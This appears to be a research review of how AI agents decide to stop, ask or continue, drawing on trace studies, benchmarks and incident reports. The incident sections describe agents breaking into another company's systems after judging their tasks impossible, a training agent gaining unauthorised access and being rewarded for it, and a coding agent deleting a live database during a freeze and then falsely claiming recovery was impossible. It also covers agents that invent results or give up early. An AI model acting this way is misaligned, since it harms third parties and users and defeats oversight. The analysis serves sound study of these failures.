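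The pairs seem to have helped more than the explanations. When Liu, Qu and colleagues had models sort 102 such conversations into "stop" and "continue", the untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, a model trained on pairs without explanations 84.9%, and a model trained with the full method 66.3%. The researchers argue that the explanations help the model generalise, but their evidence is a test on about 30 conversations, with wide margins of error.

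CaRT teaches a model to stop when it knows enough to succeed. On an infeasible task, an agent can never know enough to succeed, so one trained only this way might keep asking questions until it reached a limit. Its training would also need examples in which the last answer reveals a blocker and the agent should stop and report it.

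## Failure traces of agents that committed too early

Researchers read traces to find where a run went wrong, which a success rate does not show. In many failed traces, the agent adopts a plan early and never tests it. In the eleven-records example, the agent might start by assuming that the file once held eleven records. It recovers five, takes this as a sign that its script is nearly right, and spends the rest of the run adjusting the script. These steps are sensible if the assumption is true, but the agent never checks it.

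### How researchers read and code traces

Coding a trace means labelling its steps, for example "guessed a table name" or "repeated a failed command", so researchers can compare patterns across many runs. The labels can come from the traces themselves. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand, noted each pattern when it first appeared, then looked for it in the other models' traces.

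Other researchers start from a fixed list of failure types. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into reasoning, control flow (such as looping or stopping too early) and action (such as a tool call that contradicts the agent's own reasoning). It also warns that one bad step can lead to others, so the visible symptom may appear long after the mistake. A coder who labelled only the end of the trace about the eleven records would call the failure a "loop" and miss the mistaken assumption at the start.

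*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) used a language model to classify every failed run by four models. The most common fault was calling tools in the wrong order, often because the agent was too quick to change something. In another large group of failures, the agent stopped too early, sometimes to wait for the user to clarify something it could have worked out. The analysis covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful runs contained the same steps.

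### A run that never tested its own method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents research problems from five published machine-learning papers, with each paper's method removed. The agents received the data, some older methods to beat and a scoring script. An agent running GPT-5 beat the best older method in only one of 15 runs, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

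In one of the problems, a program learns to control simulated robots by trial and error, storing its experience in a replay buffer and continuing to learn from it. The published method adds synthetic experience produced by a generative model. The score is the average return, meaning the average reward the program collects per attempt. The best older method scored 3,395 and the published one scored 4,101.

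For one run, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the published idea but no code. The agent's plan reflected the idea accurately. The researchers had also shown that the task was feasible by restoring the removed method and coming close to the published scores.

The agent then wrote its version and launched training jobs. At one point it spent more than 55 messages monitoring a job whose log kept showing the same start-up line, and did not notice that the job had stalled. It also made three predictions or assessments that Garikaparthi and colleagues compare with the results:

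| Message | What the agent wrote | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 5245 | "Returns should improve substantially" | Returns were near zero |
| 6194 | "Results will improve as long jobs continue" | The run ended about 50 times below the older method |
| 7237 | "Pipeline is in strong state" | The average return was about 17 |

Each statement followed a code change or the launch of a job, not a test. The final average return was 71, about 2% of the older method's.

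The generative model had never produced anything. The log's count of synthetic experience was zero at every checkpoint, and the agent could have discovered the failure by reading that one number. A zero at the first checkpoint might have been harmless, because the generator needs some real experience to learn from. But the agent had written the code and could work out when the count should start to rise. A zero after that point meant that the program was not using the new method, so the returns were not evidence of whether the method worked. The agent could also have added a line of code to stop training if the count was still zero. Instead, it went through almost 2,000 messages between the first statement in the table and the last.

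Something besides the empty buffer was probably broken, because a program without synthetic experience can still learn from real experience, and this one reached a return of only 17. The agent could have checked by running the older method through the same code to see whether it scored near 3,395. That would have taken longer than reading the count, but much less time than the run wasted. Garikaparthi and colleagues list skipping this kind of check as a recurring failure in their traces.

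Three runs without the description of the published idea averaged 580, and the best reached 1,407. Knowing the right idea therefore did not prevent the run from failing. The agent assumed, without testing, that its code implemented the idea.

The three statements are striking examples that the researchers selected. They report subtler overconfidence in many other runs but do not say how many.

### Evidence that fits two stories

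A log that stops growing may mean that a job has crashed, or only that the program is slow to write its output. In another ResearchGym run, the agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, had a training log that stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent checked the log at least six times and found the same timestamp and file size. It noted that the log was stuck, but it took rising memory use as a sign that training had progressed and guessed that the output was delayed, when training had in fact crashed.

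The guess was plausible, since programs do hold back output, but the agent could have tested it by checking whether the job had saved any results since 12:57. Memory use was poor evidence because a stuck program can also occupy memory.

Another agent drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It launched three training jobs on the replay-buffer problem, found their logs empty, decided they had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. It ended with an average return of zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues fault it for not waiting. An empty log is weak evidence either way, and a one-minute trial job would have shown the agent what a healthy job's log looks like.

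Results did not improve when the researchers resumed the best run on each problem with another 12 hours and $10. The agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Agents tended to keep patching the first approach that ran at all.

Some early commitments are visible only when one compares runs. One ResearchGym problem was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. Each agent's choice would look reasonable to someone reading only that trace, but in more than 20 runs, every agent proposed the same basic recipe under a different name. The researchers suspect that the older methods in the supplied code often steered the agents towards it.

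Much newer models make related mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Reading a few of the empty replies before analysing the data would probably have exposed the mistake.

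*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which may be one reason they did not try again. The models seem to have been poor judges of whether a first attempt was good enough to keep.

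### An earlier picture from 900 traces

Roig studied Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all released in 2025 and run without extended reasoning. Each model attempted ten kinds of office task, such as creating folders, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases, about 240 times per task. The 900 traces are a random sample of 30 attempts by each model at each task, so the counts below are out of 30. The failures fell into four types:

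- The agent acted before looking, for example by guessing the names of database tables.
- It replaced something missing with a plausible substitute.
- Irrelevant data distracted it.
- It broke down while carrying out a sound plan, with malformed commands or endless repetition.

Acting before looking did not always lead to failure. On one database question, Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, and it guessed in those runs too. Typically, it queried a table called "orders", received an error, listed the tables and found that the real name was "enterprise_orders". In some failed runs it kept guessing column names, and in others it dropped the requirement to count only one region. The wrong table name did little harm because the database rejected it immediately, but the agent then had to look up the right names.

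Guesses were more dangerous when they produced no error. If an agent filters orders by the region "SW" but the database uses another code, it gets a count of zero, which looks like an answer. The agent can prevent this by listing the codes first. DeepSeek did so in 27 of the 30 sampled runs on the question that was hard for Granite, and succeeded in all 30. On a longer set of questions, it sometimes checked the codes for order status but not for location, and got wrong answers.

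How much an agent needs to read also depends on the task. On a task with four spreadsheets and six questions, DeepSeek failed in 10 of 30 runs, and in all 10 it had read only a few lines of each file. On a task with four spreadsheets and one question, it also began by reading samples of the files and succeeded every time.

DeepSeek sometimes found that a company in the question was not in the database, and then used the figures of a company with a similar name. It often mentioned the substitution, but its answer was still wrong. Granite made the opposite mistake, a false abstention, in four of its 11 failures on another question. It read the full list of tables, wrongly concluded that a necessary one was missing, and gave up.

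### Signs of settling inside a model

A trace shows what an agent wrote and did, but the agent may have settled on a path before its text makes this clear. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) looked for signs of settling in a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions by searching for documents, ten times each. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state at the fourth step of every run and measured how similar it was across the ten runs of each question. The more alike the hidden states were, the less the runs varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B and the much smaller Phi-3 14B, and it was stronger when Llama answered a second set of questions (−0.83).

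The later version of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* claims much less than the June abstract, which called the result a "diagnostic for a hidden process failure". Runs that find the same documents naturally have similar hidden states and similar lengths. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted the variation in length better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and the hidden states added nothing detectable once the researchers accounted for that similarity. The relationship was absent on hard questions (−0.02).

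Hidden states were about as similar on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (average similarity 0.932) as on those it usually got right (0.903), and the difference could be due to chance. The measure therefore detects consistency but cannot distinguish a sound early decision from a premature one.

A monitor that compared three partial runs could predict which questions would produce variable runs, with an AUROC of 0.81. The June abstract reports up to 0.97, but that test used all ten runs and left out the middle 60% of questions, which are the hardest to classify. A developer could use such a monitor to decide where to gather more evidence, but would have to start each task several times. Mehta and Datta have not tested it on programming, and a model answering questions from documents rarely takes an action it cannot undo.

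### Whether early commitment causes the failure

People who label traces often know how each run ended, which can bias their labels. They may read "Results will improve as long jobs continue" as overconfidence if the run failed and as patience if it succeeded. To reduce this bias, researchers could cut successful and failed traces off at the same point, mix them, and have people label them without knowing how they ended.

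The difficulty of the task can also mislead. Garikaparthi and colleagues report how long GPT-5 took to make its first attempt at each problem, and its average score as a share of the published method's:

| Problem | Minutes to first attempt | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explaining time-series predictions | 252 | 0.64 |
| Matching images and text | 110 | 0.63 |
| Learning new categories | 86 | 0.40 |
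| Splitting scientific text into tokens | 33 | 0.17 |
| Replay buffers | 14 | 0.14 |

Although the two columns are in exactly the same order, the table does not show that any agent would have done better by waiting longer before its first attempt. Each row is a different problem. Some problems need more preparation before anything can run, and on some it is easier to score close to the published method. A problem can also be hard in a way that gives the agent little to explore and makes failure likely. The averages come from three runs per problem, and only one of the three text-splitting runs finished the main task.

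A fairer comparison uses several attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues did this for software repair. As described earlier, they could not predict from the early part of a run which attempts at a task would succeed, although some agents had already edited code by then. If early editing itself did much harm, their predictors should probably have detected some of it. But an agent may commit later in a run, and the number of edits doesn't show whether it had read the right files first.

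Many tasks also turn out the same way in every run, so differences between runs can explain little about why an agent succeeds or fails. In Mehta and Datta's study, Llama got 64 of 100 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten. The other 13 had a mix of right and wrong answers.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing what the agent does. When told to read the database's structure first, Granite answered the question described earlier in all 30 runs instead of 13. This is good evidence that reading the structure first prevents failure on such questions. A similar instruction raised DeepSeek's success rate on the longer set from 53% to 87.5%, but it also told the model to answer zero if a company was missing. Roig had found that DeepSeek already read the structure in its successful runs, so the rule about missing companies may account for much of the gain.

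Mehta and Datta tried the reverse, encouraging a Llama agent to commit. They kept the first three steps of a run the same and then added an instruction to settle on a strategy, a neutral text of the same length, or nothing. Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with the neutral text. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no addition. Encouraging commitment therefore did no detectable harm, but the agent already got most of these questions right, and the test could have missed a small effect.

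The same design would work for the replay-buffer run. Researchers could restore the files, the running jobs and the conversation to their state just before message 5245, and then continue from there 20 times in each of four ways:

| What the researchers add | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the run was likely to fail from this point |
| A neutral message | Whether an interruption alone changes the outcome |
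| An instruction to read the count of synthetic experience | Whether the agent failed because it did not look |
| A statement that the count is zero | Whether the agent can use the information once it has it |

If the agent succeeded much more often after reading the count than after a neutral message, its failure to check would be at least part of why the original run failed. If it failed just as often when told the count was zero, it probably could not repair its code in the time left, and checking at that point would mainly have given it a reason to stop. If it often succeeded with nothing added, the original run failed partly through bad luck.

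At ResearchGym's limits, the 80 continuations would cost at most $800 and take at most 960 GPU hours. But the result would apply only to one run, which the researchers chose because it failed so badly. To learn whether agents should generally stop and check, they would have to repeat the experiment from many points in many runs. These should include runs that succeeded, because an instruction to check could lead an agent to abandon a plan that was working.

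## Case reports in which pressing on did harm

The failed replay-buffer run wasted 12 hours of computing time but did no damage outside its own files. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered another company's systems. Many of them had already concluded that their task was impossible. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

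### An evaluation with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. Each task names a known flaw in a real program and asks the agent to turn it into a working attack. Some flaws can't be turned into one because they can only crash the program. Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the test in May (*ExploitGym*, 2026).

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised an unsanctioned message board, and never-solved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there. If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved, and a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for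 longer.

Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that had found a specific blocker. The program discarded the flawed code's output, so the flaw could not affect anything else. The agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking other agents for ideas. This resembles deferral, except that none of the other agents could change or withdraw the task.

About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on the other company. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and most wanted to learn how the test was graded so they could pass anyway. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent was right that its task was impossible, but it used this as an excuse to break the rules.

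### Whether the agents could report an impossible task

None of the published accounts describes an accepted way for the agents to report that a task was impossible. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not release the prompt. Wijk and colleagues say only that the instructions limited each agent to the given flaw and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. The standard prompt sets the same limit, according to an extract in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*.

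Wang and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent uses the given flaw to obtain a secret value. An agent could presumably end its run and explain that the flaw is useless, but they describe no credit for doing so. In the experiments on impossible tasks, an explicit way to opt out greatly reduced violations by some models, so the apparent lack of one here may have mattered.

In Wang and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved seven, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, spent 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of the early stops were probably on tasks that could have been solved, since all the agents together solved 239, but the scoring cannot separate these mistaken stops from correct ones. Stopping early did save money. Opus 4.7 used about $440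 of computing for each task it solved and Opus 4.6 about $1,300, although the comparison is rough because both solved so few.

Almost none of the agents in the July incident considered alerting a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about reporting the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none reported it. One agent reasoned that reporting was not its task, and another noted that there was "No user" to tell. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

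The search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models involved in the incident and made other mistakes during the analysis. But even if the search missed nine cases out of ten, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered alerting anyone. The search looked for reports of misconduct, so it does not show how many agents thought of telling someone that their task was impossible.

### Rewards for getting round a limit

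OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained access that nobody had given it, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

The task was infeasible because the only route to the required result was unauthorised. The agent found this easily by looking through the interface, but its workaround received the reward for success. If an honest report earns nothing, a workaround that succeeds even once in a hundred attempts earns more on average, so training will reinforce the workaround.

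OpenAI unintentionally created some impossible training tasks. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It reasoned for a long time and tried to get round the restriction, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. When it reviewed part of the training of the model mainly responsible for the July incident, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on.

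### OpenAI's explanation and its confounds

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. This explanation fits what the agents wrote, but the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

The 93% figure may partly reflect how long agents worked. An agent that solves its task stops, so agents with unsolved tasks ran for longer and had more chances to find the board. A larger reasoning allowance has the same effect. To isolate the effect of impossibility, OpenAI could compare agents that had worked equally long on impossible tasks and on tasks that were hard but solvable.

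A task that has never been solved may also still be possible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to the researchers who built ExploitGym, 60–70% of the tasks could be solved with the programs' usual protections switched off. The share would be lower with the protections on.

| | Number of the 898 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Unsolved in all the runs by Wang and colleagues | 659 |
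| Never solved by any model, according to OpenAI | 198 |
| Impossible, by the benchmark authors' estimate | about 270–360 |

The fall from 659 to 198 suggests that most of the tasks unsolved in May were solvable, but too hard for that experiment's agents within its time limits. A better model may also solve some of the remaining 198.

The estimate of impossible tasks is higher than 198, so unless the estimate is wrong, models must have "solved" some tasks that the authors consider impossible. A likely reason is that an agent can obtain the secret value without using the given flaw. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 obtained the value on 210 tasks but used the given flaw on only 120 of them. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used, according to Wijk and colleagues, so its count of solved tasks may include some that were solved without the given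 flaw.

Before the July runs, OpenAI could have looked for tasks with no successes and examined them by hand. Removing them all would have been a mistake, because a test of a model's limits must include tasks that earlier models could not do. It would make more sense to keep the doubtful tasks and give credit for a well-supported finding that a flaw is useless.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was in training while earlier agents were using an improvised message board, so it may have learned to look for one. We can't tell from the 95% figure which model was more likely to join the attack without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

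OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have, to measure the models' full abilities: filters for dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its level with a plain prompt. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and "could" may describe the best case. Still, a drop that large would mean that an impossible task leads to a break-in mainly when the harness does little to discourage one.

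### A deleted database and a wrong claim about restoring it

Agents have also done harm on feasible tasks by assuming that a destructive step was safe. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that it still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his trial, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

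Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), but it skipped this check. Showing him the change would have taken one message and a few minutes of his time. If reviewing a change takes five minutes and losing the database would waste 100 hours of work, review is worthwhile if it prevents more than one such loss per 1,200 changes. The agent had even less reason to skip the check during the freeze, because Lemkin had already refused permission for any change.

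After Lemkin confronted it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model's after-the-fact account of an action can be plausible without matching the actual cause. A trace from just before the deletion would be more informative.

After deleting the database, the agent made the opposite mistake and told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data. The software blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack quotes Replit's introductory documentation, which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The agent could have checked this by reading for a minute. A rollback also discards later work, which would have been a good reason to ask Lemkin before starting one, but not to tell him it was impossible.

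This false abstention could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. He had some reason to doubt it, since the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent had also invented data and test results. When an agent says that something cannot be done, the user should ask what it tried or read to reach that conclusion.

Masad announced better rollback tools and separate databases for development and live data. The separation is the stronger protection, because an agent working in development cannot delete the live data even if it skips every check.

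### A disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an AWS cloud service went down while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the system, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, but Amazon says the claim that it affected AWS is entirely false.

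The skipped check was a second person's approval. Engineers normally needed it for such changes, but the engineer in this case did not need it, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's article. Kiro also asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon says that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A colleague might have needed half an hour to read the plan and ask whether customers were using the system. At that rate, preventing one 13-hour outage in every 26 reviews would save as many hours as the reviews took. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

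Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The access controls explain why Kiro could delete the system, but not why it chose to do so when a smaller repair might have worked. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same choice, but we don't know whether one would have, so for now the case is better evidence about permissions than about Kiro's judgment. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare how often engineers and agents delete live systems when they have the same permissions and similar faults to fix.

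### Why these cases give no rates

A single case can prove that something is possible. After the OpenAI incident, a developer can no longer assume that an agent with an impossible task will at worst waste its budget. A detailed case can also reveal a missing safeguard, such as the separation between Lemkin's databases, and suggest an experiment. A developer can't estimate how likely an agent is to do harm from these three cases, because that requires counting the times when nothing went wrong.

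Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the OpenAI incident, but the company withheld the exact number. If there were 20,000 and tasks were spread evenly among them, about 4,400 had a task that no model had ever solved. At most 1,200 agents joined the main board, so most of the 4,400 did something else. They may have given up, cheated in another way or worked until their budgets ran out.

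The 700 agents that joined the attack count as one event for estimating how often such attacks start, because they did not act independently. They read each other's messages, and more than 90% of those that had been on the board for several hours before the attack joined it. If the first few agents had not found one another, there might have been no attack.

Harm also determines which cases people hear about. Three reports could come from 30 false continuations or from 3,000, depending on whether one in ten or one in a thousand did serious damage. False abstentions are probably even less visible. If an agent wrongly tells a shop owner that a report can't be produced, it won't make the news, and the owner may never learn of the mistake. A developer who relied on published incidents would therefore tend to make agents too cautious.

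OpenAI could get much better evidence from its incident by randomly sampling all the July runs, including those that never touched the board, and recording how each one ended. Experts would have to judge which of the sampled tasks were impossible. The result would still apply only to those models with their safeguards reduced, but it would show how many agents stopped when they should have and how many gave up on a task they could have done.

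## What developers instruct agents to do, and how the tools are used

An agent takes instructions from the person who sets its task, but its developer has also trained it to follow general rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. These documents cover model behaviour in general, but parts of each bear on when an agent should start, ask or stop.

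### The published rules

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of the new text with the old, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), shows that a model should now follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check if it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, one of the Spec's five values, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

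In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to state explicitly which instruction it could not fulfil and then attempt the others, or to refuse if there was no way to proceed. This rule was part of the chain of command, which sets the priority of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

The revised Spec also tells a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Under this rule, a test setting would not have justified a break-in by the agents in OpenAI's July incident.

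At the same time, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which no user or developer can override, to user level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he passes on an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference. The change seems reasonable when the loss would be the user's own, since a user may be happy to risk an old backup. It is harder to justify for a shared database, because one user can't accept a loss for everyone who relies on it. The Spec's other rules on harm still apply in that case.

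Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should ideally raise concerns before taking on a task rather than abandon it midway. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. The constitution says the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it may simply report that.

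Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models aims to keep people in control of very advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

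### The same three tasks under each set of rules

If a shop owner asks an agent to rename a product category on a test copy of the shop's website, and one command can undo the change, the agent should just make it. The side effects are negligible, so the agent has no reason to ask under the Spec, and the constitution favours choices that are easy to reverse. Microsoft's rule about failing a task doesn't apply, because there is nothing to work around. Decision theory supports the same choice, since a check is worth little when a failed attempt loses almost nothing.

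The owner then asks the agent to move the whole shop to new software, which will take two days, and to "keep the customer discounts". The shop has two discount schemes, one of which closed to new customers last year. OpenAI's 2025 text is useful in this case because it has the agent consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants. The work of moving the product pages is the same under either reading of the request, but the discount setup depends on which schemes the owner means. The agent can therefore ask about the discounts and start on the product pages. The constitution recommends the same thing more directly, since it covers what to do while waiting for an answer. Microsoft's rule doesn't help, because neither reading breaks a rule.

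The Spec and the constitution let the model decide how much doubt justifies a question. OpenAI's phrase, "as appropriate", could fit the behaviour of either a cautious model or a hasty one. A developer who wants consistent behaviour has to be more specific, for example by telling the agent to ask whenever a wrong guess would waste more than an hour of work.

Suppose the owner also wanted returning customers to be able to pay without re-entering their card details. After moving half of the accounts, the agent learns that the old payment company will not release the stored card numbers. It also finds a password that might let it copy them anyway. All three sets of rules forbid using the password. Microsoft's draft states this most bluntly, and the revised Spec adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

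The agent still has to decide what to do with a shop that is split between two systems. Under the 2025 Spec's rule, it would report that it cannot move the card numbers and carry on with the remaining instructions by moving the other accounts. But the owner might prefer to keep the old system if customers would have to enter their cards again. Microsoft's rule requires the agent to fail the task, but the agent could do so with the accounts half moved, all moved or all restored. It is safest to get the shop into a working state and ask the owner whether to finish or go back.

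In this case, Anthropic's advice on timing is most useful before the work starts. An agent that wanted to raise its concerns then would have asked, before moving any accounts, whether the payment company allowed exports. The advice could do harm if a model took it as a reason to finish any work it had begun. Some blockers appear only during the work, and the agent should stop for those no matter how late they appear.

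### Rules and behaviour

These documents set out what the companies want from their models, and the companies acknowledge that the models fall short. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the revised Spec still says production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution. It calls getting agents to pursue the right goals "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development", and knowing when to stop and ask is part of that problem. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, reports significant gaps.

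OpenAI has measured compliance with a set of tests that covers the whole Spec:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Models from GPT-5 onwards do better than earlier ones, but they don't improve steadily from one to the next. The figures also average over subjects as different as tone and safety. If one test in twenty were about impossible tasks, a model could fail all of those and still score 95%.

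The experiments on impossible tasks are less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol broke its instructions on most of the large programming tasks whose tests contradicted the description. Compliance also depends on the harness, and giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a person prevented most of its violations. A rule that a model should report impossible tasks is therefore much more likely to work if the product gives it a way to report them.

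### Planning modes, approvals and checkpoints

Products can also make an agent investigate first, instead of leaving that choice to the model. In a planning mode, such as the one in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the agent can read files and search a project but cannot edit anything. It writes a plan, and the user approves it or asks for changes before the agent starts to edit. The agent cannot skip this step because it has no access to editing tools until the user approves the plan. An instruction in the prompt is less reliable. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to show him every change before making it, but the agent deleted his database anyway.

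Even without a planning mode, a product can ask users to approve each action, which was Claude Code's default in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This helps users catch dangerous commands, but they can easily miss a mistaken plan. For example, a user who sees forty sensible edits in a row may not notice that they all rest on a misreading of "keep the customer discounts".

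A checkpoint, by contrast, is a copy of the project's files that the product saves before the agent changes them, so that the user can go back if the work turns out badly. This reduces the loss from a failed attempt, which makes investigating first less valuable, as in the earlier worked example. But a checkpoint protects only what it saves, so restoring the shop's files would not recall an email to its customers or undo a refund.

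Programmers disagree about whether a separate planning stage is worthwhile. Its defenders argue that a plan exposes the agent's assumptions while they are still easy to correct. In the shop example, the owner can read a line such as "copy both discount schemes" in a few seconds, and might otherwise discover the mistake only after two days of work. The planners that Cheng and colleagues tested offer some support because they greatly reduced false continuation, but the researchers tried them only on impossible tasks.

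Critics object that an agent writes its plan when it knows least, then takes its early guesses as settled. User approval could make this worse, because an approved plan becomes an instruction, and an agent that finds a better route may still treat the plan as binding. Little direct evidence supports this. Mehta and Datta found no detectable loss of accuracy when they told an agent to settle on a strategy early, but most of their questions were easy for it. The ResearchGym agents kept patching their first approach even though no user had approved it, so agents can also get stuck without a planning mode.

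A plan can reduce this risk if it lists the facts it depends on and what the agent should do if one of them is false. For the shop, it might read "Confirm that the payment company exports card numbers. If it does not, stop before moving any accounts." The user then approves both the check and the steps that depend on its result.

The critics also argue that better models need planning modes less. Suppose a user takes 5 minutes to read a plan and spots half of any mistakes, and each unnoticed mistake wastes an hour. If one plan in five contains a mistake, reading saves an average of 6 minutes, slightly more than it takes. With a better model that makes a mistake in one plan in twenty, reading saves only 1.5 minutes, less than it takes. But if a mistake would waste ten hours, reading the better model's plan saves an average of 15 minutes. The critics are therefore probably right about short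 tasks. On long tasks, the greater loss from a mistake can outweigh the better model's lower error rate, and people tend to give better models longer tasks.

A product company could test this by turning on the planning mode for a random half of suitable tasks. It would have to count the time users spend reading plans and making corrections, and report long and short tasks separately.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

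Anthropic's study is the best evidence so far on ordinary use. It draws on interactive Claude Code sessions and a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude Code turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October and January.

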